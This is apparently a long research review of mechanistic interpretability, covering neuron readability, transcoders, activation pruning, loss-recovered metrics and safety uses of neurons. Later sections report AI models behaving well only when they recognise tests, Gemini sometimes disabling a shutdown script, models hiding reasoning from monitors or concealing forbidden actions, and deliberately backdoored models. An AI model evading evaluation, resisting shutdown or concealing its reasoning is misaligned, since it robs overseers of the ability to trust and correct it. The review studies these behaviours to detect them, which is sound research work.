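A small circuit can still consist of unreadable neurons, so Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons in their circuits could be interpreted. They used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a type of question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude with a transcoder. The method picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. Arora and colleagues looked up automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, selected 23 especially meaningful ones, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a chosen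 factor. This changed the model's answer in the expected way for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

The group labels are neater than the descriptions of the neurons in them. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". A bigger problem is that 234 of the 257 neurons are not in any group. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections, and on the agreement task about 100,000 were needed to reach a faithfulness above 80%. So having describable neurons did not give the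 researchers a short explanation of how the model answers a question, even one with a one-word answer. They write that an automated pipeline they built later, which traces and describes circuits, largely addresses this.

### A car, a cat and a V shape

Cammarata published his essay in October 2026 and calls it a working hypothesis. Much of it concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on an interview in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks this neuron responded to a V shape shared by cats and cars. If so, the neuron had one function, which researchers mistook for two.

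Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there until later neurons recovered it. Superposition depends on this recovery, as in the triangle example. When Cammarata looked again, he found that nothing later in the network uses this combination of dog neurons. He knows of no published circuit in which a feature is stored and recovered this way.

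That left the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture. To test this, he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that have since become standard. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

He also trained versions that differed in size by up to a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the smaller networks should have responded to more unrelated things. His result is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' finding that an ordinary language model became only slightly more readable when it had eight times as many neurons.

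The retrained networks are good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the reason InceptionV1 was hard to read. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle far more than an image classifier's 1,000 categories.

Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

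Recursive generalization and superposition predict different things. In superposition, features that share a neuron can be unrelated, and sharing works better if they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, a chain of sensible steps should connect them, and researchers can look for it by following the neuron through training. However, people who look hard enough can find a link between almost any two things. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions look about as coherent as real neurons, so it would help to know how often people also find such chains in random mixtures of text.

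In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In OpenAI's 2023 project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to newer models and better tools. For example, one tool that used only the preceding text reported that a neuron for the Titanic also had several unrelated jobs. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat".

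He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how many weak activations one includes. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. These weak activations make sense, but "the Titanic" doesn't accurately describe everything the first neuron responds to.

The news report also includes criticism from Potts and from Jacob Hilton of ARC. Potts thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because researchers could have a good description of nearly every neuron and still not know how hundreds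 of thousands of them work together, as the Dallas circuit illustrates.

### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons are already the right units, a second network trained to find better ones might find the same neurons again. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on 13 existing transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

To compare the two, they needed a single reading direction for each neuron, whereas a gated neuron has two, g and u. When the gate value is large, SiLU(g · x) is close to g · x, so the activation is close to a product, which one can rewrite as a difference of squares:

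(g · x)(u · x) = ¼ [((g + u) · x)² − ((g − u) · x)²]

When the gate is open, the activation is therefore strongly positive if the stream points along g + u and strongly negative if it points along g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two cases as separate units, like Cammarata's poles. Each unit has one read direction and one write direction.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both of its directions closely match those of one such unit, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers. Some neuron features in a Llama model correspond to the 28 neurons that do most of the addition in one layer. Removing these features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%.

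They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. If a feature is really part of the model, it should appear in both transcoders. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 22,000 features in a dictionary of 1 million recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when each sign is counted separately. Neuron features made up 78% of the recurring features in the smallest dictionary and 48% in the largest. So training a larger transcoder mostly added features that depended on the random starting weights.

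This is some evidence against the idea that transcoders uncover a larger network hidden in the layer. Linda Linsefors (2026) offers a possible explanation in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that models pack features together in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is needed more in the stream and overlap in both places would create too much interference. She thinks correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worth it. She also points out that VPD, a Goodfire method for breaking MLP layers into parts, finds fewer active parts than there are neurons.

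Some of the evidence from Shabalin and Piotrowski counts against this view. They looked for units that detect specific word pairs, testing 1,500 pairs. The best transcoder feature fired on the right pair at its strongest activation 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and no single neuron represented the color. The transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. So some neurons do mix concepts, and combining neurons can sometimes separate those concepts.

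The readability test measures how easy it is to tell the passages that activate one unit from those that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations. Whether this matters depends on how much the model uses the weaker activations.

### Removing 92% of the activations

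In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, Cammarata among them, measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that splits its MLP layers into experts. For each token, the experts chosen in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero in every layer at once, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

If the original loss were 2 nats, this would be a rise of about 0.06 nats, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.94 on average. The model therefore gets most of its ordinary predictive performance from a small share of its expert activations. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their effect in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range. This follows partly from the architecture, since a neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. But the architecture alone doesn't explain why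 the loss rose so little, because thousands of weak activations could have added up to a large effect.

The 92.2% figure leaves out the model's one shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers did not prune. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group that publishes as inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert's neurons are counted. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12% to stay within the same rise in loss, so the share is still small either way.

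The group also ran the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and found how many neurons each one had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number of neurons needed went up in every family without experts:

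| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction. But most of these neurons may have little to do with the particular token, because the test ranks them by how strongly they fire rather than by their effect on the answer. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement are a better guide to how many matter for a narrow question than the larger counts, which better reflect everything the model is doing at one position.

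inneratom-ai also questions how far the results depend on the use of experts. A neuron in an expert only sees the tokens that the model sends there, so it may look selective because of this sorting. In two models with experts, the group replaced the model's own sorting with a standard clustering method applied to the same tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

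### Describing a neuron by its uses

A neuron's strong activations could matter to the model even if they occurred on unrelated passages. Tigges and colleagues therefore studied each neuron's function and treated the similarity of its top passages as secondary. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons its output had affected. They grouped the resulting small circuits by similarity and called each group a mode. Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that affected the model far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

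This partly explains why earlier researchers, who judged neurons by whether the passages looked alike, saw more polysemanticity. A weakness of the new criterion is that the number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. The study also uses random directions as a baseline, because a procedure that sorted any direction into a few neat modes would reveal nothing about neurons in particular. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

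They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. Given only the description, another model had to tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy because a random passage is rarely about ships, so "ships" would be a good enough description of the Titanic neuron. "French" would probably be enough for the French neuron.

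In a harder test, the model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with these predictions and measured how much of the loss increase from ablating the neuron this undid. For strong activations, the predictions undid 73% of what perfect predictions could. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and perfect predictions in this range could undo 0.008 of that, the model's predictions would undo about 0.006. So the descriptions capture a good deal of how strongly a neuron fires, as well as when it fires, but they still miss about a quarter of the effect in the range where neurons are easiest to describe.

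In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is harder with a vague label, because the writer needs to know what increases the activation. It also shows that a description can apply beyond the passages the agents based it on.

### One neuron and two Johns

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron outputs when it fires, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

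One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires when the model has to name either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These prompts have almost nothing in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic to anyone who studies only what activates it. An automatic description of its activations does not mention John. But in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John".

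This is easy to miss because of the neuron's sign. Its gate is open only when u · x is negative, so the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output vector w, and the direction for "John" is −w. Someone who interpreted w would get the neuron's effect backwards.

If neurons took part in many unrelated features, a neuron would often add several unrelated concepts each time it fired. A neuron shared by "John" and "basketball" would always add both, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Elhage and colleagues saw this cancellation in their toy network for absolute values. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

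The John neuron also shows what this result does not cover. The apostle and the program share a token, and the neuron promotes it for both, but it does not help the model tell them apart. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John" leaves open how the model worked out that "John" was the answer. For that, one needs to know what made the neuron fire, and the firing patterns are still mixed. (Their third finding, that facts are spread over many neurons but remain readable, bears on this.)

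Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that the directions that represent a concept change from one layer to the next. Researchers would then need a new dictionary for every layer, and a neuron's output could mean something different by the time it reached a later neuron. If the meaning is instead stable, researchers can interpret an output vector once and use the result throughout most of the model, much as Elhage and colleagues could study the matrices of an attention head once. Virtual weights between distant layers also become easier to interpret.

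### Unusual inputs

Most of these results come from ordinary text or simple questions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that researchers took up interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior. On familiar text, people can often guess what a model will do by reading the prompt, so an explanation has to be more informative than the prompt.

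The writer asks for tests on several kinds of text. One is a sequence that follows a new, randomly generated rule, which the model has to learn from the prompt. Others are strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

A description based on common passages may not mention what else activates the neuron in such inputs. A mode that almost never occurs in ordinary text could be the one that matters in a jailbreak. The pruning result is also an average over text. If weak activations were essential for one token in a thousand, removing them could add 10 nats to the loss on that token and only 0.01 to the average.

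Existing work partly answers this objection. In one test, agents wrote text to activate a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of real text. This goes outside the usual range, though the agents chose what to write. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Neither result shows that the descriptions hold for random words or for a rule the model has just learned. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that their results cover only base models and mostly English text.

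### Where machine bias could still be

If the strong form of the machine-bias account is right, most of the rules in an MLP layer match no human concept. Weak activations would be an obvious place to find such rules, since they are numerous, small and hard to describe. The pruning experiment is a good test of this because it removed all the weak activations at once instead of one by one. Removing them raised the loss by only 2.9%.

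Shabalin and Piotrowski pruned much more heavily in Gemma 3 4B, down to about 50 activations per layer. At first, the pruned layer's output was further from the real one than a constant average would have been. They then trained a single linear map to correct the output. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced the layers, although the layer outputs were still less accurate. Because the correction has no information about which weak neurons fired, much of what the weak activations did for the predictions must have been either unnecessary or predictable from the strong ones.

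These results make it unlikely that most of the useful computation is in weak activations, at least in the parts of the models that the researchers pruned. They don't rule out many useful nudges. In the earlier example, a nudge to "the" was worth 0.0001 nats, so 0.06 nats is enough for about 600 nudges of that size at every token. Nudges could also be in the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. It is active on every token, which would suit adjustments that apply to all kinds of text.

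Researchers also disagree about whether weak activations are meaningless. Cammarata's examples, such as the steam engines, are loosely related to what the neuron detects when it fires strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski believe from informal checks that weak activations can be at least as interpretable as strong ones, although their test gave lower scores when it included them. They suggest that weak activations fall into several coherent clusters, so a single label would fit them poorly even if each cluster had a clear meaning.

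If the strong form is true, most machine bias must be in the strong activations that pruning keeps. Part of it could be in the variation that descriptions miss. The simulations of Tigges and colleagues left about 27% of the repairable damage unrepaired, which may come from the kind of variation that Greenblatt thought mattered in the French neuron. They tested neurons individually, so the errors could partly cancel or add up when descriptions replace many neurons at once.

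The output vectors could contain the rest. When the John neuron fires, the vector it adds raises the logit of "John", but it also shifts the logits of the other 128,000 or so tokens, mostly by tiny amounts. These small shifts could be random, or training could have tuned them so that they improve the prediction when added up across thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap would count the neuron as adding one concept in either case. Pruning can't distinguish the two possibilities, because keeping the activation keeps both its large effect on "John" and its small effects on the other tokens.

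## How much of a model's performance explanations recover, and how much they need to

When Tigges and colleagues replaced neurons' strong activations with predictions from written descriptions, the predictions recovered 73% of the performance that perfect predictions would have recovered. This figure is hard to interpret. Researchers usually measure an explanation's quality by the share of lost performance it recovers, and that share can be high even if the explanation misses everything that makes a large model better than a small one.

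### Why the percentage looks so high

Loss recovered is calculated from three losses on the same text: the loss of the unmodified model, the loss after ablating a component, and the loss after replacing that component with an explanation.

Loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_model)

If ablating a layer raises the loss from 2 nats to 3, and an explanation brings it down to 2.2, the loss recovered is 80%. A value of 0% means the explanation is no better than removing the layer, and a negative value means it is worse.

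The same formula works for an explanation of a whole model, with a crude text predictor as the baseline. Most of the model's gain over such a baseline comes from easy predictions. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens, of which 90 are easy, such as the end of a common word, and 10 require knowledge. The baseline has a loss of 7 nats on every token, while the model has a loss of 1 on the easy tokens and 4 on the hard ones. The model's total loss is therefore 90 × 6 + 10 × 3 = 570 nats lower than the baseline's. An explanation that matches the model on the easy tokens and the baseline on the hard ones lowers the total by 540 nats, so it recovers about 95% of the loss without explaining any of the predictions that require knowledge.

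*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* points out that GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already closes most of the gap in average loss between an ablated model and GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score well by covering only what GPT-2 small can also do.

A worse baseline makes the percentage higher still. Researchers often compare SAEs with a baseline that sets the whole residual stream to zero halfway through the model. This might raise the loss to 13 nats, which is worse than giving each of 50,000 tokens the same probability (10.8 nats). If the original loss is 2 nats and the loss with the SAE is 3, the loss recovered is 91%. But a rise of 1 nat is large for a language model, because it means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 2.7 on average.

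### Converting loss into compute

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, prefers to measure the damage by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the damaged one. Loss falls predictably as training compute increases, but each equal reduction takes more compute than the last. Going from 2.0 nats to 1.5 therefore takes much more compute than going from 5.0 to 4.5, although the two drops are equal on a linear scale.

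Some of the loss can never disappear, because nobody can always guess how a text continues. The rest is the reducible loss. Suppose that it falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is the training compute. This exponent is close to what DeepMind's 2022 study of the Chinchilla model implies. If an explanation multiplies the reducible loss by r, the damaged model performs like one trained with this share of the original compute:

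C_equivalent / C = r^(−1/0.15) ≈ r^−6.67

Doubling the reducible loss gives 2^−6.67, or about 1% of the compute. Even a 10% rise gives 1.1^−6.67, or about 53%.

The table applies this to a hypothetical model with a loss of 2 nats, of which 1.7 is irreducible. It compares the result with loss recovered measured against two baselines, the destroyed model at 13 nats and a predictor at 7 nats that uses only token frequencies.

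| Loss with the explanation | Loss recovered, baseline of 13 | Loss recovered, baseline of 7 | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 53% |
| 2.11 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 12% |
| 2.30 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 1% |
| 3.00 | 90.9% | 80.0% | 0.006% |

The pruning result for neurons also looks worse on this scale. If the model that Tigges and colleagues pruned had the losses in this example, the 2.9% rise would be equivalent to losing about 69% of its training compute. With an irreducible loss of 1.5 nats instead of 1.7, it would be about 52%. These conversions are rough because nobody knows the irreducible loss exactly and the right curve for a given model is hard to find.

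They also compare a large model with a damaged layer to a small intact model, and the two are quite different even if they have the same average loss. The damaged model might still recall obscure facts that the small one never learned, while making odd mistakes in grammar. Bushnaq suggests talking to the damaged model to find out how it is worse, and another researcher suggests comparing its scores on tests of different subjects.

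### The argument for 99%

Greenblatt used the same idea in the 2023 dialogue to argue that explanations need to be far more accurate than they are. He cared about explaining what separates GPT-4 from GPT-2, because the dangerous abilities of future models will be ones weak models lack. He estimated that an explanation reduces GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5 if it recovers less than 98% of the loss, measured against a baseline that predicts from the frequencies of tokens or pairs of tokens. He called this a ballpark figure he would have to check, and suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models.

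In the imaginary model, the missing 2% can matter a lot. Recovering 98% of performance from a baseline loss of 7 nats leaves a loss of 2.1. The reducible loss is then a third higher than in the original, which is equivalent to training with about 15% of the original compute. The missing 2% doesn't necessarily contain the new abilities, but it is large enough to contain all of them. Greenblatt worried that an explanation of 90% of performance would cover only things that never posed a safety concern.

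Nanda asked whether it would help to report instead how much of the loss difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation recovers. The reply was that this only rescales the number. If the small model has a loss of 3 nats and the large one has a loss of 2, an explanation with a loss of 2.1 recovers 98% of the difference between the large model and a baseline of 7, and 90% of the difference between the two models. Someone still has to decide whether 90% is enough, but the rescaled figure is harder to misread because an explanation that covers only what the small model can do scores 0%.

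Nanda called the argument about GPT-3.5 compelling but did not accept the threshold. He thought most of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. An average rise in loss of 0.03 nats could come entirely from 1% of tokens, each worse by 3 nats. He recalled that, in models much smaller than GPT-3.5, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* had found a similar pattern, in which larger models predict more tokens almost perfectly instead of improving evenly across all tokens.

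If he is right, researchers might be able to explain the crucial places and ignore the rest, but they can't tell from the average loss whether they have succeeded. An explanation that recovers 99% could miss the 1% of tokens where the large model is better, while one that recovers 80% could cover them all. This is a good reason to stop using average loss as the target, though a low recovery percentage is still not reassuring.

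Nanda also argued that ablation itself does damage. Suppose one component adds 5 to a token's logit and another always subtracts 4, for a combined effect of 1. An explanation that captures 80% of the first component's effect adds only 4, so the combined effect falls to zero. Replacing activations can also change the scale by which the model divides the residual stream, or create combinations that later layers have never received.

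The skeptics thought the loss more likely rises for a simpler reason, which is that the explanation is wrong in some important way. They were willing to let researchers retrain the rest of the model around an explanation, or fit a linear correction on top of it. If the damage came only from clumsy ablation, such a repair should remove most of it. The linear map that Shabalin and Piotrowski fitted to pruned layers removed most of the damage to the model's predictions, which is some support for Nanda's view. But the repair must stay simple, because a large enough one could learn the task itself and make the explanation look better than it is.

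One proposal in the dialogue is to replace average loss with a task that a large model can do and a small one cannot, and to measure how much of the gap between them an explanation closes. For example, GPT-4 solved roughly 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and GPT-3.5 solved roughly 20%. An explanation that retained a score of 40% would account for two thirds of the gap, and easy predictions would contribute nothing to that figure. Greenblatt would have found such a result impressive but did not expect it to be easier to achieve, since programming also uses a large part of the model. Nanda had a similar concern about multiple-choice questions, because they depend on factual knowledge that is probably spread across many MLP layers.

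A commenter under the dialogue agreed that something like 99% was a reasonable standard but would apply it to a narrower claim, that a fairly small set of variables almost completely determines some other variable in the model. Such a finding is useful even if nobody yet understands how the variables interact, because it rules out other influences on that variable. The relationship has to be precise, since a loose one rules out very little.

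### What explanations have recovered

The measured figures are mostly far below 99%. Some of the best-known ones concern attention heads.

Induction heads are among the field's most famous discoveries. In strict induction, if a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the logit of "B". The participants in the dialogue estimated that a short program implementing this rule would recover about 10% to 20% of what a real induction head contributes, relative to replacing the head's output with its average. One of them based this on earlier experiments. Nanda did not claim that the heads do only strict induction, and he listed several variants, such as matching a longer passage before copying, or choosing between "B" and "C" when "A" has preceded both.

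Nanda's best example was a copy-suppression head in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. When the model is about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, this head lowers the word's logit. Two of his students and a collaborator restricted the head to this behavior, and it retained 77% of its effect on the loss across a broad range of text. When they also restricted the information the head uses to choose where to attend, keeping only what was important according to their explanation, the figure fell to between 30% and 40%.

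The higher figure is for a description of what the head does, and the lower one is for a more specific account of how it does it. The team also examined a random sample of the cases where the head helped most but their automatic filter had not recognized copy suppression. Most were variants of it, such as when a word had split into different tokens because it had no space in front. So the description may be better than 77% suggests, but the mechanism remains poorly understood. The skeptics replied that 30% to 40% was not a complete explanation and that the required standard might be "many nines of reliability".

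These figures are also shares of a single head's contribution. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so explaining three quarters of one explains very little of the model. Errors also may not stay small when explanations replace many components at once. If replacing each of 30 layers with its explanation raised the loss by 0.03 nats, and these increases added up, the total would be 0.9 nats. In the imaginary model, an increase of 0.03 nats is equivalent to losing about half the compute, and 0.9 nats to losing well over 99.9% of it.

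SAEs have the same problem. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single place in the residual stream usually made a model perform as if it had been trained with less than 10%, or even less than 1%, of its actual compute. The best result he knew of was about 10%, for OpenAI's 16-million-item SAE on GPT-4. To study a circuit that runs through several layers, researchers need several SAEs at once, which could lower the figure further.

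Other researchers agreed with the choice of scale but thought an SAE could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute. Reconstruction alone is easy, since a list of the model's own activations reconstructs them perfectly. An SAE also has to be judged on how well people can explain its features, and improving either reconstruction or explainability can make the other worse.

Researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving this trade-off. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they report that the error in methods of this kind shows no sign of disappearing. Larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error is not just interference between features. The researchers say transcoders have the same strengths and weaknesses.

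### Replacing a layer with sentences

Even a perfect SAE or transcoder would still only be a list of numbers and directions. People also need descriptions of its items, and these add errors of their own. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, measured both kinds of error together in one MLP layer:

1. The researchers trained a transcoder to imitate the layer.
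2. An automated system wrote a short description of each transcoder unit.
3. A language model received the descriptions and the text, and predicted how strongly each unit would fire.
4. The predictions replaced the real activations, and the second half of the transcoder turned them into an output for the rest of the model.

Using the descriptions raised the loss by about as much as replacing the transcoder's entire output with zeros, so they recovered roughly none of the transcoder's contribution to the model's performance. The result was similar for an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer.

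A fairly good description can still fail in this way, because a transcoder has many units and only a few should fire. Suppose it has 100,000 units, of which 50 should be active at a given token. If the predictor wrongly activates 0.5% of the others, it adds about 500 false activations to the 50 real ones, and the layer's output is mostly wrong. Testing whether a description picks out the right passages for one unit at a time would hardly detect this problem. The problem was smaller for Tigges and colleagues, because their descriptions replaced one neuron at a time and the 73% covered only its strong activations.

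If the strong form of the machine-bias account is true, this kind of substitution test should fail. But the failure here is only weak evidence for that account, because the descriptions were simple and the study concludes that more detailed ones are needed.

A newer method avoids describing thousands of units separately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One copy receives a vector from the residual stream and writes a text about it. The other tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text has to contain information about the vector. The explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, and they revealed, for instance, what a model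 had inferred about a user's occupation.

This is a much better result than the earlier attempt at putting activations into words, but an autoencoder's text describes what information is in the stream at one point, not how an MLP layer computed it. The text could read well even if the layer had computed that information with millions of meaningless nudges. The training also doesn't directly reward explanations for being faithful, or even readable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay, objects that one cannot trace which part of a vector led to which part of the text, and that the model writing the text may make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly checked their case studies with other methods, but someone who relied on the texts for every decision could not check them all.

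### Useful without being complete

Nanda said in 2023 that he would be notably less optimistic about the field if explanations had to recover 99% of a model's performance. By 2025, he had largely given up on reaching that level. Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. But Nanda thinks a partial understanding can be enough for many purposes.

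Google DeepMind supports this with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction for test awareness by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction from the residual stream, the rate rose to about 8%.

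The team needed only one direction to show that a reassuring result was wrong, without needing to know how the model recognized a test or what most of its MLP neurons were doing. SAEs, which the field had worked on for years, did no better at the task. Google DeepMind points out that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misbehavior, and so caused the behavior it seemed to reveal. Its researchers don't think this happened, but the risk exists whenever people intervene on something they only partly understand.

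They propose to judge all interpretability work by tasks like this one. They couldn't tell from loss recovered how much error is acceptable, or what a lower but nonzero error means for an SAE's usefulness. They learned more from specific predictions. They had expected classifiers built on a few SAE items to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, since each item was supposed to stand for something meaningful, but for the most part they did not. SAEs were more helpful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents whether it is familiar with a person or place. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also called probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, boring but effective, and recommended a portfolio of methods.

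The Google team's view of networks is close to a mixture of the accounts in this debate. In a footnote, they describe some legible structure that accounts for the main factors behind a model's behavior, followed by a long tail of rules of thumb that get messier and more obscure but still help the model perform well. They think the field has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the tail. They are willing to ignore the tail, or to put limits on what it could do, and accept that their understanding will be incomplete.

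The critical essay on pragmatic interpretability argues that this approach will crowd out efforts to understand models. A method that looks inside a model has to compete with asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning, which are far easier. Researchers will then keep whatever beats these baselines on a given task, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. An example from Google DeepMind shows how well simple methods can work. When its model Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once they clarified the prompt, Gemini always allowed the shutdown, so they never had to look inside the model.

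Reading a model's reasoning may become less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. This makes even imperfect methods of inspecting activations more valuable. It is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Even a partial account of what the model was "thinking" at the time is useful in these investigations, because they often depend on it.

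Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors that use it. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

### Neurons as safety tools

Single neurons can be useful in the same way. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could do jobs that researchers usually train a separate tool to do. An AI agent or a simple search for similar text chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the words their output vectors promote. The method required no labeled examples.

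Checking whether the chosen neurons fire detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream at every token, whether or not the neuron fires, changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Both results are good evidence that the descriptions are right about something the model uses. The descriptions could still be incomplete, since a neuron that fires on most harmful texts is useful even if nobody can explain why it fires more strongly on some than on others.

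Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems. Some had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, or had picked up a trait from another model's text that seemed unrelated to it. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so an auditor could use the neurons that changed as clues to what the training had done. Even an incomplete account of the model can be useful here, because the auditor only has to understand what changed.

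Another test used models that had gone through "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Success normally means the model gives fewer correct answers on a test of that knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the ones whose effects generalized seemed to work similarly to backdoors. Examining the neurons helped show this, while a developer who looked only at the test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone.

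### What the unexplained part could hide

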